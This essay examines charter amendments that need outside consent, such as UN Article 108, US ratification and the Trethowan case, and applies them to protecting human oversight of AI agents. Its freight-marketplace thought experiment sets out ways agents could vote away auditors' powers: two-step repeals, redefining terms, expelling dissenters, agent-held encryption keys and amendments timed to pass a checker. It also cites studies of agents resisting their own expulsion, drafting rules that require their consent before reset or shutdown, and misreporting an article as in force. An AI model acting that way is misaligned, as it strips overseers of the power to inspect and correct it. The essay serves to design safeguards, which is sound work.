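# Charter amendments that need outside consent: ratifiers, vetoes and human oversight of AI agents

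## What it means for an amendment to need outside consent

A charter is the highest written set of rules of a body, such as a country's constitution, a charity's articles of incorporation or the founding treaty of the United Nations. Among other things, it sets out how the body makes its lower rules. Most bodies that run on written rules have a charter, and nearly all charters include a procedure for changing the charter itself. The voting body is whoever votes under that procedure, such as a parliament, an assembly of state delegates, a board of trustees or the whole membership of a tennis club.

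In the simplest case, a charter amendment passes once enough members of the voting body vote for it. Some charters also require the agreement of a person or institution outside that body. The Washington State Legislature's *Approval of amendments by third parties* (2021) lets a nonprofit write into its articles that an amendment needs the recorded approval of a specified person or group, as well as the vote of the board or the members. The Vermont General Assembly's *Approval by third persons* is a very similar law. For example, a family that donates its house to a museum might ask for this power so that entry stays free. The board then could not charge an entrance fee without the family's approval, even if it voted unanimously for one. In both states, the board also needs the family's approval to delete the approval requirement. Otherwise it could delete the requirement first and then introduce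 the fee.

Consent of this kind is outside consent, and whoever has the power to give or refuse it is a ratifier.

The idea could now apply to AI agents, software systems that negotiate, buy or operate equipment on someone's behalf. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, treats a modern office block as a society of agents acting for the tenants, the building's operator and the electricity grid, and proposes a constitution that binds every agent, whoever built it. Changing its most protected rules would require notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human signature. The paper is a research agenda with one invented example, so it offers no evidence of how well such a rule would work in practice.

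### Adoption, ratification and vetoes

A charter amendment that needs outside consent must be adopted and then ratified. Adoption is the vote by which the voting body approves the text. *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), defines adoption in treaty law as the formal act that fixes a proposed treaty's form and content. The adopted text has no effect until it is ratified. For a treaty, ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* adds that signature alone does not bind a state to a treaty that is subject to ratification, and that the interval between the two gives a government time to seek approval at home. Trade unions often work the same way. Negotiators agree a pay deal with the employer, the members vote on it,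 and the old contract stays in force until they have voted.

The interval between adoption and entry into force can be long. The UN General Assembly adopted a text enlarging the Security Council on 17 December 1963, and it came into force on 31 August 1965, the day the last permanent member of the Council handed in its ratification (United Nations, *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, 1963). Some amendments are adopted but never ratified. Both houses of the US Congress passed the Equal Rights Amendment by the necessary two-thirds in 1971 and 1972, but too few states ever ratified it (Tsebelis (2025), *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on constitutional amendments). An amendment can also fail at adoption even when the ratifiers are willing. In the same book, Tsebelis (2025), in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, reports that every US state had signalled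 it would ratify a ban on burning the flag, but the Senate fell one vote short of adopting it.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, which here means the rule that stays in force if no amendment succeeds. Two sisters who jointly own a flat are each a veto player over its sale. Ratifiers and veto players overlap but are not the same. An amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, so any 13 can block it together but no state can block it alone. An EU treaty change needs ratification by every member state, so each is a veto player.

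Requiring outside consent is a form of entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Entrenchment doesn't have to involve outsiders. Israel's parliament can pass most of its Basic Laws by simple majority, but it needs 80 of its 120 members to extend its own term. Ghoroghi's imaginary building has two levels of entrenchment. The agents may shift the normal summer temperature band of 21 to 26 degrees with a logged consent. The absolute ceiling of 28 degrees, which protects occupants who take no part in the bargaining, can change only through the slow procedure, which requires a human signature.

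### Seventy votes against the auditors

Suppose five firms trade on an online marketplace for road freight, and each runs 20 AI agents there. The 100 agents post loads, bid for them and sign contracts. They also vote on amendments to the marketplace's charter, which need 70 votes to pass. One clause of the charter lets human auditors read all the agents' logs and suspend any agent. This is an oversight clause, meaning one that lets humans inspect, correct, suspend or stop agents.

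The clause can be in danger even if no agent is hostile to people. A suspended agent misses its bookings, and its firm pays the penalties. An agent with instructions to keep lorries full and costs low therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to favour fewer suspensions, and so do the other 99. If one agent proposes deleting the clause and the agents vote 70 to 30 in favour, the clause is deleted. The auditors then have no power under the charter to open a log or stop an agent, though they may keep some rights under national law or under contracts with the firms. A single careful firm cannot prevent this, because even if all 20 of its agents vote no, the other four firms still have 80 votes.

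A higher threshold helps only when some of the voters object. In Benin in 2017, a plan to rewrite about a third of the constitution, including the presidential term, failed because it fell three votes short of three quarters of the parliament. If the marketplace's threshold were 90, any 11 dissenting agents could save the auditors, and if it were 100, one could. But if all 100 agents vote alike, they clear every threshold, including unanimity. That is a more realistic worry for software than for members of parliament, since five firms may well license the same underlying model and give it similar instructions.

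A second vote by the same body helps even less. Costa Rica's assembly reads a proposed amendment three times, six days apart, before it decides whether to discuss it. Tsebelis judges that this makes an amendment only slightly harder to pass, because the same parliament votes each time. The delay has some value because it lets outsiders notice the proposal, but it doesn't give them the power to stop it.

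Requiring repeated votes constrains amendments only if the voters change in between. Belgium requires an election between the two votes. Its governing coalition passed a set of reforms in the first vote in 1965, lost its large majority at the election, and never held the second vote because its new partner opposed the plan. The electorate was in effect the outside party whose consent was needed. Politicians in Luxembourg made a similar rule almost meaningless by declaring, before each scheduled election, that they intended to revise the constitution, which left virtually every new chamber free to do so. In the marketplace, an election would be an even weaker check, because the firms could replace all 100 agents with fresh copies of the same model and get the same 70 votes.

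Court review is a more serious rival, because judges can stop a body whose members all agree. According to Tsebelis, they strike down an amendment either because somebody broke the procedure or because the content violates a limit in the constitution, such as a clause that nobody may amend. Colombia's Constitutional Court used both grounds to block a third consecutive term for President Álvaro Uribe, having earlier let the amendment allowing a second one stand. In the marketplace, 70 agents voted to delete the oversight clause and no clause forbids the deletion, so an arbitrator would have no grounds to object, however bad the idea. A ratifier could refuse the same lawful amendment simply out of dislike.

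Courts can also remove the limits they are supposed to protect. Honduras had an explicitly unamendable limit on presidential terms, but its court, under extreme pressure from the president, declared the limit itself unconstitutional. Bolivia's court used the same argument in 2017, a year after voters had kept the limit in a referendum. Outside consent is vulnerable to such pressure too, as a case from Guyana shows.

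Guyana's legislature unanimously supported an amendment against discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation. Christian groups campaigned against it, the president declined to ratify it, and it died when the six-month time limit ran out. The case clearly distinguishes outside consent from other safeguards, because every voter agreed and the text broke no rule, yet one person who was not among the voters stopped it. It also shows a risk of outside consent, since the president's veto protected a status quo that left a minority without protection. A veto over changes to the marketplace's charter would preserve a bad clause as readily as the auditors' powers.

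### Delegates and agents

Treaty practice suggests that the outsiders whose consent is needed should be the people who sent the voters. In an international organisation, delegates debate and adopt a text, and their states then ratify it through their own parliaments or governments. The state is the same throughout, but it is represented by different people at each stage, and those at home haven't spent months in the negotiating room.

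An AI agent also has a human principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who answers for it. In the freight marketplace, the principals are the five firms. There is a decent argument that the principal's consent ought to be necessary anyway. In Ghoroghi's building, the agent that acts for the tenants may relax the comfort band by one degree in return for payment, but it has no authority beyond that. If an agent cannot concede a second degree without exceeding what its principal allowed, it is hard to see how it could vote away the principal's right to have it stopped. The treaty rule that a signature does not yet bind the state rests on similar reasoning.

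The parallel is weaker than it looks, though, and it gives way at the two points that matter most.

A government that dislikes how its delegate votes can send new instructions or a new delegate. Only some principals of AI agents could do the same. Ghoroghi expects that tenants in particular will have agents acting for them that they never commissioned, and such a tenant may have nobody to contact and no contract to cancel. A freight firm can presumably switch its agents off, but if it does all its booking through those 20 agents, that means leaving the marketplace, and a firm will hesitate to do that over a clause about log files.

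The other difference is how well ratifiers can understand what they approve. The governments that ratified the Security Council amendments had legal staff and more than a year and a half to consider changes to three articles. In Ghoroghi's worked example, the grid's agent asks for a cut in electricity use, and checking software rejects the operator agent's first plan after 19 seconds and accepts a revised one after 47. In that time, the tenants' agent also logs a change to the comfort band. No human could have followed these steps or objected to them in time. Ghoroghi keeps the slow, signed procedure for protected rules such as the 28-degree ceiling, so those would not be amended this quickly. But the person who signs still has to work out what a change to a machine-readable rule will do once 100 agents start acting on it, because signing without understanding the change is consent only on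 paper. The only help available may come from the agents that wrote the change.

Suppose the marketplace also requires the firms' written consent after an amendment wins 70 votes from the agents. The firms might refuse to give up the auditors, but they might also sign gladly, because they bear the losses when an auditor suspends an agent. Harmless amendments, such as a new code for refrigerated loads, would have to wait for the firms' signatures too, and a firm may realize it can demand something in return for signing. Would requiring the firms' consent keep the oversight clause in place, and how many changes that nearly everyone wanted would the marketplace lose?

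## Deciding which clauses need outside consent

In the freight marketplace, requiring the firms' consent for every clause of the charter would delay harmless amendments. If the requirement covers only the oversight clause, the agents can get rid of the auditors without amending that clause, for example by cutting the audit budget to zero. A drafter therefore has to decide which clauses the agents may change alone. Researchers who built or designed agent societies in 2026 made very different choices.

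### What agents may amend today

Emergence World is a simulated town in which software agents run by large language models talk, trade, steal and vote. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four copies all the agents used the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town started with the same five-article constitution, and the agents could revise any part of it with 70% support, without needing human approval. When a proposal passed, another language model, the Town Hall Administrator, carried it out, even if the proposal removed an agent or changed the settings of the simulation.

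The Claude agents added 32 articles, the mixed town 15 and the Gemini agents 12. The Grok and GPT-5-mini agents added none, and all of them died before the 15 days were up. On their first day the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of trust scores. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, so a 70% threshold blocks very little in such a town.

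These runs can't show whether agents would vote away human oversight, because the starting constitution had no oversight clause to delete. The closest clause kept an agent responsible for what it did before it renamed or copied itself, "unless explicitly revoked by agent consensus", so the agents could vote to end that responsibility. Akkil and colleagues report only one run per town. Repeat runs showed the same broad pattern, but the counts varied.

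The 70% rule appears in two versions. The text of the constitution requires the votes of 70% of all agents, but the description of the platform has a vote among the agents present at the town hall. The log of the Claude town fits the stricter version, since a proposal there needed six votes besides its author's. A drafter needs to resolve this ambiguity. If only 28 of the marketplace's 100 agents turn up, 70% of those present is 20 votes, which one firm's agents can supply on their own. "All agents" is also unclear, because it could include dead ones. Seven of the ten agents in the mixed town were dead by the end, and if they still count, the three survivors could never amend anything again.

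In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) gave six agents a blank constitution and let them amend it every ten turns by simple majority, in three different games. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members should pay to punish one another, although this is a well-known way to stop free-riding in one of the games. The researchers think self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate sanctions on their own members. If they are right, agents are unlikely to write an oversight clause or restore one they have deleted. But the evidence is weak. All the agents ran on one model, some of them did propose a 5% penalty for low contributions, and the Claude agents in Emergence World taxed their own inactive members on day one.

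*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishery in which five agents write laws as short Python programs. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. The agents can change catch limits, fines, the shared treasury and the membership, but they can't change the program that checks each law before the vote. That program rejects a law that creates money from nothing, for instance, but lets through a law that expels a member.

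*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reserves much more to humans. It proposes an economy in which agents with different owners write rules as smart contracts, programs that execute automatically on a public blockchain. Agents write the lowest tier of contracts, which sets tasks, budgets and deadlines. Only humans can change the top tier, which contains the economy's mandate, its hard constraints and the record that ties every agent to a human owner. A middle tier sets the procedures for legislating, carrying out work and adjudicating disputes. For now agents can't change that tier either, but the paper describes an extension that would let them propose changes to it. A drafter who likes the extension should consider the three procedures separately. Letting agents propose changes to how they debate carries little risk, but letting them propose changes to adjudication is riskier, because that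 procedure governs the human panel that can freeze the agents.

AgentCity is still a design. Apart from a prototype with five legislating agents, Ruan and Zhang offer only hypotheses for a preregistered experiment, and later that year Rehm also noted that AgentCity had no completed evaluation. It also goes further than outside consent, because only humans can amend the top tier and there is no agent vote to ratify. Under outside consent, agents who spot a flaw in a protected clause can still adopt a fix, and a human then decides whether it takes effect.

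### Should agents have to consent to their own correction?

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had agents write a charter from scratch. In each of 40 sessions, one language model played six or seven characters, among them an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who debated and voted on the rights, obligations and red lines of an "AI nation". Rules about consent appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions. Some require an agent's own consent before anyone rolls it back to an earlier state, merges it with another agent, rewrites its values or terminates it. One bans resetting an agent without its consent "except as a necessary, proportionate, and audited last resort".

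The 35 sessions don't measure what AI agents want, because the agents were instructed to write the rights of agents in a virtual world that humans could at most visit. Only 13 of the 40 texts contain any provision about humans. Still, a drafter who lets agents propose amendments should expect to see this one, which reverses outside consent by giving a veto to the agent that humans want to correct.

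There is a reasonable case for it. Suppose 31 of the marketplace's 100 agents oppose deleting the oversight clause, just enough to block the deletion. If the other agents can reset those 31 to a state from before they objected, the block disappears. A reset also destroys memories that the auditors may need as evidence. And if some AI systems turn out to have interests, which is an open question, then the human right to bodily integrity that Ricaud and Galushko see behind the clause would carry some weight here too.

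The case against requiring an agent's consent is stronger where human auditors do the resetting. People use rollback and termination to correct an agent that has gone wrong, and an agent whose goals have drifted will decide whether to consent based on those goals. Rehm's results give some idea of how it would decide. In seven of eight models, agents were less willing to pass their own expulsion bill when the preview showed that it would remove them than when it would remove a peer. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own bill 85% of the time when it would remove a peer and 3% of the time when it would remove the model itself. Yet Rehm could also raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91% with a single sentence in the prompt. An agent's consent may therefore reflect little more than its instructions.

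Ricaud and Galushko also note that consent normally presupposes that whoever agreed still exists afterwards. After a rollback, the agent that exists is an earlier version that never agreed, and no clause in the 40 texts deals with this. Of the 86 clauses on termination, 27 demand due process or adjudication without naming anyone to provide it, so an agent could contest its termination indefinitely.

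The clause would still be useful if it only forbade agents to reset each other and required auditors to keep a copy and a record whenever they reset an agent. A version that makes auditors wait for the agent's permission weakens the oversight clause, so it should need outside consent wherever the agents put it in the charter.

### The two-step repeal

Suppose clause 12 of the marketplace's charter is the oversight clause, and clause 30 requires the firms' written consent for any amendment to clause 12. Nothing protects clause 30 itself, so 70 agents can vote to delete it on Monday, and the same 70 can delete clause 12 on Tuesday without the firms' consent. Both votes are valid under the charter.

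Clause 30 can close this gap the way the nonprofit laws of Washington and Vermont do, by covering "clause 12 and this clause". It would then need no further clause to protect it, because the Monday vote would also need the firms' consent.

Politicians in Australia tried the two-step repeal, and the courts stopped them. In 1929 a conservative government in New South Wales wanted to prevent a future Labor government from abolishing the Legislative Council, the upper house of the state parliament. The parliament added section 7A to the state's constitution, which required voters to approve any bill to abolish the Council, or to repeal section 7A itself, in a referendum before the bill could go to the Governor for assent. Labor won the 1930 election, and both houses then passed two bills without a referendum, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the Council. Arthur Trethowan and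 other members of the Council sued to stop the government from presenting the bills for assent, and won. The High Court of Australia upheld the decision by three to two in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* in 1931, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, agreed in 1932.

The majority relied on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. It required a colonial parliament to make laws about its own constitution, powers and procedure in whatever "manner and form" the law in force at the time prescribed. Section 7A was in force and prescribed a referendum, so the parliament had to hold one even to repeal it. The Council could still be changed with voters' consent, as it was in 1933, when they approved a reform. They refused to abolish it in 1961.

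This result depended on the wording of section 7A, but also on the New South Wales parliament being unable to repeal the Act of 1865 or dismiss the judges in London. Owen Dixon, one of the High Court majority, thought that a similar clause in a British statute would bind only until the King assented to its repeal. A self-protecting clause in an agent charter likewise depends on enforcement outside the agents' control.

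### Other clauses that can disable the auditors

A drafter can test each remaining clause by imagining a majority that wants to escape inspection and asking whether changing the clause would help it. Changing the code for refrigerated loads clearly wouldn't, but changing several clauses that look purely administrative would.

Changes to definitions are the easiest to miss. If the charter defines a human principal as "the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts", the agents could amend this to "the registered account on whose behalf an agent acts". An agent can hold an account, so an agent could then give the principal's consent. The agents could also redefine "log" to exclude messages between agents of the same firm, or "suspend" to mean a pause of one minute. Agents can also blur a definition without bad intentions. Ricaud and Galushko found 41 clauses that give agents a right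 to modify themselves, but the agents in their 40 sessions never distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting their own objectives. A charter that lets agents "learn" freely may therefore allow both.

The rules for appointing and dismissing ratifiers need protection because agents that can replace the people who refuse consent don't need to persuade them. In AgentCity, the human panel that decides on changes to the top tier has rules on its minimum size, its members' conflicts of interest and the vote needed to remove a member. Those rules should have the same protection as the contracts the panel guards.

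Changes to membership can have the same effect. If the marketplace's ratifiers are its member firms, a vote to expel the one firm that always refuses also removes the need for its consent, and a vote to admit three shell companies adds three ratifiers that will approve anything. Voting weights matter less because they affect only adoption, and the ratifiers must still agree afterwards. They matter more if the ratifiers turn out to be weak. Suppose the charter requires 70% of agents, and 60 of the 100 want to delete the oversight clause. If they can first expel 15 opponents, they have 60 votes out of 85, or just over 70%. The agents in Rehm's fishery often tried to expel each other. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of 2,171 proposals, although the voters passed only 1.6% of them.

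Funding can fall short even if nobody attacks it. In AgentCity, a 2% fee and fines pay for governance rewards, insurance and subsidies. Ruan and Zhang calculate that the default settings would bring in $51,000 a month against spending of $98,700, and they rely on humans to adjust the settings. A charter that guarantees the auditors a fixed sum has a similar weakness, because auditors who can follow 100 agents can't follow 10,000 on the same money. Protecting a share of the marketplace's revenue, or a minimum ratio of audits to contracts, would be better.

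The instruments that measure compliance belong on the list as well. Ghoroghi relies on a software model of the building to check every command before it takes effect, but stresses that the model is fallible, so someone must govern how its margin of error is declared. If the agents could widen the permitted error on a temperature reading from half a degree to three degrees, the 28-degree ceiling would in practice become a 31-degree one without an amendment. The official copy of the charter also needs protection. In the mixed town of Emergence World, one agent announced that Article 15 was active when the voters had rejected it.

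A list of protected clauses still can't catch a clause that doesn't exist yet. One of the texts from Ricaud and Galushko's sessions gives every agent an encrypted space of its own and adds that "cryptographic keys are managed solely by the AI". If the marketplace's agents added that as clause 31, the auditors would keep all their powers on paper and be unable to read a single log. So the charter also needs a test based on effects, and a sentence that gives the protected clauses priority over all others. With the oversight clause, the definitions, the ratifiers, membership, funding, and the register and measuring instruments as clauses 2 to 7, the rule could read:

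> 1. Clauses 1 to 7 prevail over every other clause. An amendment to any of them, and any other amendment that reduces what the auditors can read, correct, suspend or stop, has no effect until the ratifiers consent in writing.

The priority sentence makes mistakes in applying the effects test less serious. If clause 31 is adopted without outside consent because nobody foresaw its effect, the auditors can still demand the keys, since clause 2 overrides it.

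The list should probably stop there. Protecting more clauses makes the charter harder to change, even where nearly everyone wants the change, and ordinary rules go out of date. Niranjani and colleagues saw this in a game where players pay into a common pool, which the game then multiplies and shares out. They used an automated search for the best rules when the pool grew by half, which produced rules such as "contribute 10 tokens". They then kept those rules but made the pool shrink by a quarter. On their combined score for productivity, survival and harm, the fixed rules now did worse (0.477) than no rules (0.513), and agents who wrote their own rules did best (0.536). A rule about bidding or delivery times is more like the contribution rule than like the right to inspect a log, so the agents should be free to change it.

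### Covering only the changes that loosen oversight

As drafted, clause 1 requires consent even for an amendment that gives the auditors more power. A directional rule would require the ratifiers' consent only for amendments that loosen oversight. Amendments that tighten it would take effect on adoption.

A directional rule avoids delay when the agents vote to extend oversight. Suppose they discover that some of them are fixing prices through private messages that aren't logged, and 85 agents vote to add those messages to the logs. Under a directional rule, the auditors can start reading the next day. Under the original clause 1, they have to wait for the firms, one of which may be profiting from the price-fixing. The directional rule also gives ratifiers fewer chances to demand something in return for a signature.

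But under a directional rule, agents that adopt a stricter rule need outside consent to return to the old one, so they may hesitate to try anything strict. The charter can reduce this problem by letting a tightening amendment carry an expiry date and not counting its expiry as a loosening. A directional rule also lets agents use oversight against each other. Eighty agents from four firms could vote that the auditors must suspend the fifth firm's agents after a single complaint, and since this is stricter oversight, nobody outside would have to agree. The exemption from consent should therefore apply only to amendments that treat all agents alike.

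A bigger difficulty is that people will disagree about whether an amendment strengthens or weakens oversight. Requiring two auditors to sign every suspension protects firms from a careless auditor, but it also slows the suspension of a dangerous agent. A similar dispute reached court in California. Voters there passed Proposition 103, a law on insurance rates, in 1988, and allowed the legislature to amend it without another popular vote only to further its purposes. The legislature later exempted one kind of insurance from the rate controls, judging that this met the condition. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the state's Supreme Court held that it didn't and struck the exemption down.

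### Who classifies an amendment

The agents who propose an amendment shouldn't have the last word on its direction, for the same reason that the California legislature shouldn't. Software could judge the direction with less effort. AgentCity automatically checks each new contract against four criteria, such as whether it stays within budget, before the contract takes effect. But such a program catches only the problems its programmers foresaw.

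Rehm's experiments show how an amendment can get past a checker that tries it out. He varied only the timing of an expulsion law. When the expulsion happened at once, the victim's name appeared in the checker's preview, and 8% of votes were in favour. When the same expulsion waited for a future crisis, the preview showed no effects, and support rose to 55%. Giving the voters the full source code didn't close the gap, although most of them could describe the removal in their own words. An agent majority could weaken the auditors' powers in the same way, by accident or on purpose. An amendment under which auditors may suspend any agent "except on days with more than 50,000 loads" would appear neutral in a trial run on a quiet day. Whoever classifies an amendment should judge it by the loosest oversight it would ever permit.

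A language model could read the text with that question in mind, but it would make mistakes. Akkil and colleagues had a model search the agents' actions for deception, and it flagged 28 cases in the mixed town. When they checked these against the town's records, 12 were real, 7 were false alarms and 9 couldn't be verified. That error rate is tolerable for a first filter, where a false alarm only sends a harmless amendment to a human, but not for a final decision.

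The ratifiers have the opposite bias from the agents. If they classify amendments themselves, they can call the code for refrigerated loads a loosening of oversight and demand something in return for their consent. This suggests that a third party should classify them, such as an arbitrator whom neither the agents nor the ratifiers can dismiss alone. Even a third party needs a rule for doubtful cases. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar question about the documents that set the values of a national AI model, but does not settle what separates a permissible change from a fundamental revision. Its procedure lets participants propose that a provision count as "contested", which gives minority wordings a place in the text. The proposer has to prove that the provision qualifies, which limits how often the label is used.

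Whoever claims that an amendment to an agent charter doesn't need consent should have to prove it. The marketplace loses some time if the arbitrator wrongly sends an amendment to the ratifiers, but if the arbitrator wrongly exempts one, it may lose the auditors, who are the people most likely to notice the mistake. The same rule can cover mixed amendments, such as one that opens every log to the auditors but limits each suspension to an hour. The arbitrator treats the whole package as a loosening, and agents who want the logs opened quickly can propose that part separately.

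## Choosing who must consent

Clause 1 of the marketplace's charter doesn't specify who "the ratifiers" are. The five firms are the obvious choice, but they may be a poor one because suspensions cost them money. Article 108 of the UN Charter is the best-known rule that gives a veto to a few named parties, and its record shows fairly clearly which amendments such parties reject or ratify.

### Article 108 step by step

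An amendment to the UN Charter starts in the General Assembly, where two thirds of all members (129 of 193) must vote for it. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no. The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have one vote each at this stage and no veto.

Then two thirds of the members, again 129, must ratify the text, including all five permanent members. Any one permanent member can therefore block an amendment. So can any 65 other members together, because only 128 would be left to ratify it. Once enough members have ratified it, the amendment binds every member, including those that voted against it.

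The United Nations' *Protocol of Entry into Force of the Amendments* (1966) reproduces the Charter's amendment article, which has members ratify "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". Each state therefore decides for itself who must consent. The US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators could block an amendment that every other government had ratified. If a marketplace's rules ask only for "the firm's consent", each firm can likewise decide who gives it, and could let its purchasing software sign. The drafter of those rules should name the human officer who signs for each firm.

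Someone also has to collect the ratifications. The UN's founders gave that job to the US government for the original Charter but named no one for amendments. According to the United Nations' *Articles 110 and 111*, the Secretary-General wrote to every foreign minister in April 1964, four months after the Assembly adopted its first amendments, to explain why he would do it. The collector has some influence because they decide when the last consent counts. Schwelb (1965), in *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter of the United Nations*, notes that the Secretary-General used the date the United States handed in its ratification document, and that nobody had published the date the president ratified.

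### How much each consent counts

In 1954 the American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to compare the parties to such a rule. If the parties consent one after another, the party whose consent completes the requirement is decisive. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is decisive.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem own a boat, and selling it takes two consents, one of which must be Ana's. The three can consent in six orders. Ana is decisive in the four orders where she goes second or third. In the other two she goes first, and whoever goes second is decisive, which is Ben in one order and Cem in the other. Ana's index is therefore 67%, and Ben and Cem have 17% each.

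With 193 members the same reasoning takes a little arithmetic. If all five permanent members happen to be among the first 129 to consent, the member in position 129 is decisive. Writing C(n,5) for the number of ways to choose five from n, the chance of this is

C(129,5) / C(193,5) = (129 × 128 × 127 × 126 × 125) / (193 × 192 × 191 × 190 × 189) ≈ 0.130.

In the other 87.0% of orders, at least one permanent member comes later than position 129, and whichever of the five comes last is decisive. Permanent members also pick up a little of the 13.0%, since the member in position 129 is one of them with a chance of 5 in 129. Together they have

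0.870 + 0.130 × 5/129 ≈ 0.875,

or 17.5% each. The other 188 members share the remaining 12.5%, which gives each of them about 0.066%. By this measure the consent of France counts for roughly 263 times as much as the consent of Brazil.

These shares always add up to 100%, so they don't measure how often amendments pass. If 100 firms must all agree to an amendment, each has an index of 1%, which looks modest and even democratic, but the charter will hardly ever change.

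The random order also leaves the parties' opinions out of the calculation. The permanent members disagree about a great deal, but all five want to keep their veto, so each would block an amendment that abolished it. The freight firms may instead all consent to an amendment. If all five must consent, each has an index of 20%. But if cheaper suspensions would win over one firm, they would probably win over the other four, so on this question the marketplace would have close to a single ratifier.

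Nor does the index reflect who writes the text, which turned out to matter a great deal in 1963.

### Three amendments in eighty years

| Adopted | In force | Change | Last consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Security Council from 11 to 15 members, Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 | United States |
| 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Security Council votes needed to call a conference to review the Charter, from seven to nine | Botswana |
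| 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | Economic and Social Council from 27 to 54 members | United States |

The second amendment corrected an oversight in the first, which had raised the Council's voting majority from seven to nine but left a "seven" in Article 109. Replacing it took 30 months. The United Nations list of ratifications shows that all five permanent members had consented by 18 October 1967, and that the amendment then waited for ordinary members until Botswana became the eighty-third of 124 members to ratify. So a permanent member was decisive in two of the three cases, and it was the same country both times. Three cases are too few to test an index of 87.5%.

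No fourth amendment has succeeded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the failure of most reform efforts to each permanent member's power to defeat an amendment alone. Japan, Brazil, Germany and India, who want permanent seats, declared on 22 September 2026 that a majority of UN members supports adding both permanent and elected seats, and complained that eighteen years of negotiations had achieved little. In *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?*, Yokota (2026) points out that supporting "expansion" is different from voting for a text that settles who gets which seat, and that even if a majority voted for such a text, the five permanent members would still have to ratify it.

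### How the 1963 amendments won five consents

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 113 by December 1963, most of the new ones from Africa and Asia, but the Security Council still had 11 seats. Latin American governments proposed 13, which the United States was ready to support. On the afternoon of 16 December, African, Asian and Latin American delegations agreed on 15 instead, and on 27 seats rather than 24 for the Economic and Social Council. A committee voted on the new text that evening, and the Assembly adopted it the next day. The vote on the Security Council was 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions.

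Of the five permanent members, only the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan that then held China's seat, voted for it, and it abstained on the Economic and Social Council. The UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting* records the others' reasons. The Soviet delegate voted no, saying that no amendment was possible while the West kept the People's Republic of China, the government in Beijing, out of the UN. France also voted no, because it had not had time to study the matter thoroughly. Britain abstained, citing its particular responsibilities under Article 108. The United States abstained too. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, later told the Senate that one of the main reasons was the lack of time to consult it. Senator Fulbright, the Senate committee's chairman, replied that this was unusual deference and that he had never heard of it before.

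Algeria's delegate had asked the governments that couldn't support the text to abstain, because a no vote would be hard for their parliaments to reverse later. Both permanent members that voted no ratified anyway. The Soviet Union was the first of the five, handing in its ratification on 10 February 1965. Seven weeks earlier, the New Zealand Press Association's *Enlarged Council* (1964) had reported the approval of the Soviet parliament's Presidium. The United Kingdom followed on 4 June, the Republic of China on 2 August, France on 24 August and the United States on 31 August, less than 21 months after adoption.

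The American reasons are the best documented. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), Rusk stressed that the amendments left the American seat and veto unchanged. He also calculated that if Western Europe and Latin America sided with the United States, it would need only one African or Asian vote to reach the new majority of nine, and none to block a resolution. Schwelb thought this too optimistic because it assumed that the United States, Britain and France would vote together, and they had split over the Dominican Republic that spring.

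Rusk also argued that refusing would not preserve the status quo. African and Asian states would no longer accept the informal 1946 agreement on sharing the elected seats, and if the Council stayed at 11 they would claim seats that Europeans and Latin Americans regarded as their own. The Latin American governments knew this too, since the African and Asian groups had promised them their existing seats for only one year. In political science, a win set is all the changes that every required party prefers to the status quo. The United States might have rejected 15 seats in 1955, but by 1965 the alternative was a yearly fight over six elected seats, so the win set had grown.

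The French government supported enlargement because it thought the General Assembly had taken over too much of the Security Council's work, and that a Council with more African and Asian members would have the prestige to win it back. The British had favoured enlargement all along. The Soviet Union never explained its change of mind to the Americans, and Rusk could only guess that it wanted to please the African and Asian governments. The official Soviet objection also no longer applied, because Beijing had announced, even before it had its seat, that it would not oppose the enlargement. Albania, which often spoke for Beijing at the UN, had already voted in favour in committee.

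So the delegations that wrote the final text got governments that had wanted 13 seats or a postponement to accept 15. These delegations were the agenda setters, meaning they chose the text that the others could only accept or reject, and they came from the group of countries with the tiny index.

This is not very reassuring for a charter that protects human oversight. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) notes that the reform took little from the permanent members and none of their power. They have never ratified anything that reduced their power. They defended their own position and were willing to trade almost everything else. Agents who want weaker auditors could write an amendment that leaves the firms' right of consent untouched, cuts suspensions by half and arrives just before the busy season, and firms that care only about their own position will sign it.

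### Who speaks for a veto holder

A veto that belongs to a named party becomes unclear when people dispute who that party is. Two governments claimed to be China from 1949 on, and a delegate in the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 115th Meeting* (1958) warned that any Charter amendment would raise the question of which one had to ratify it.

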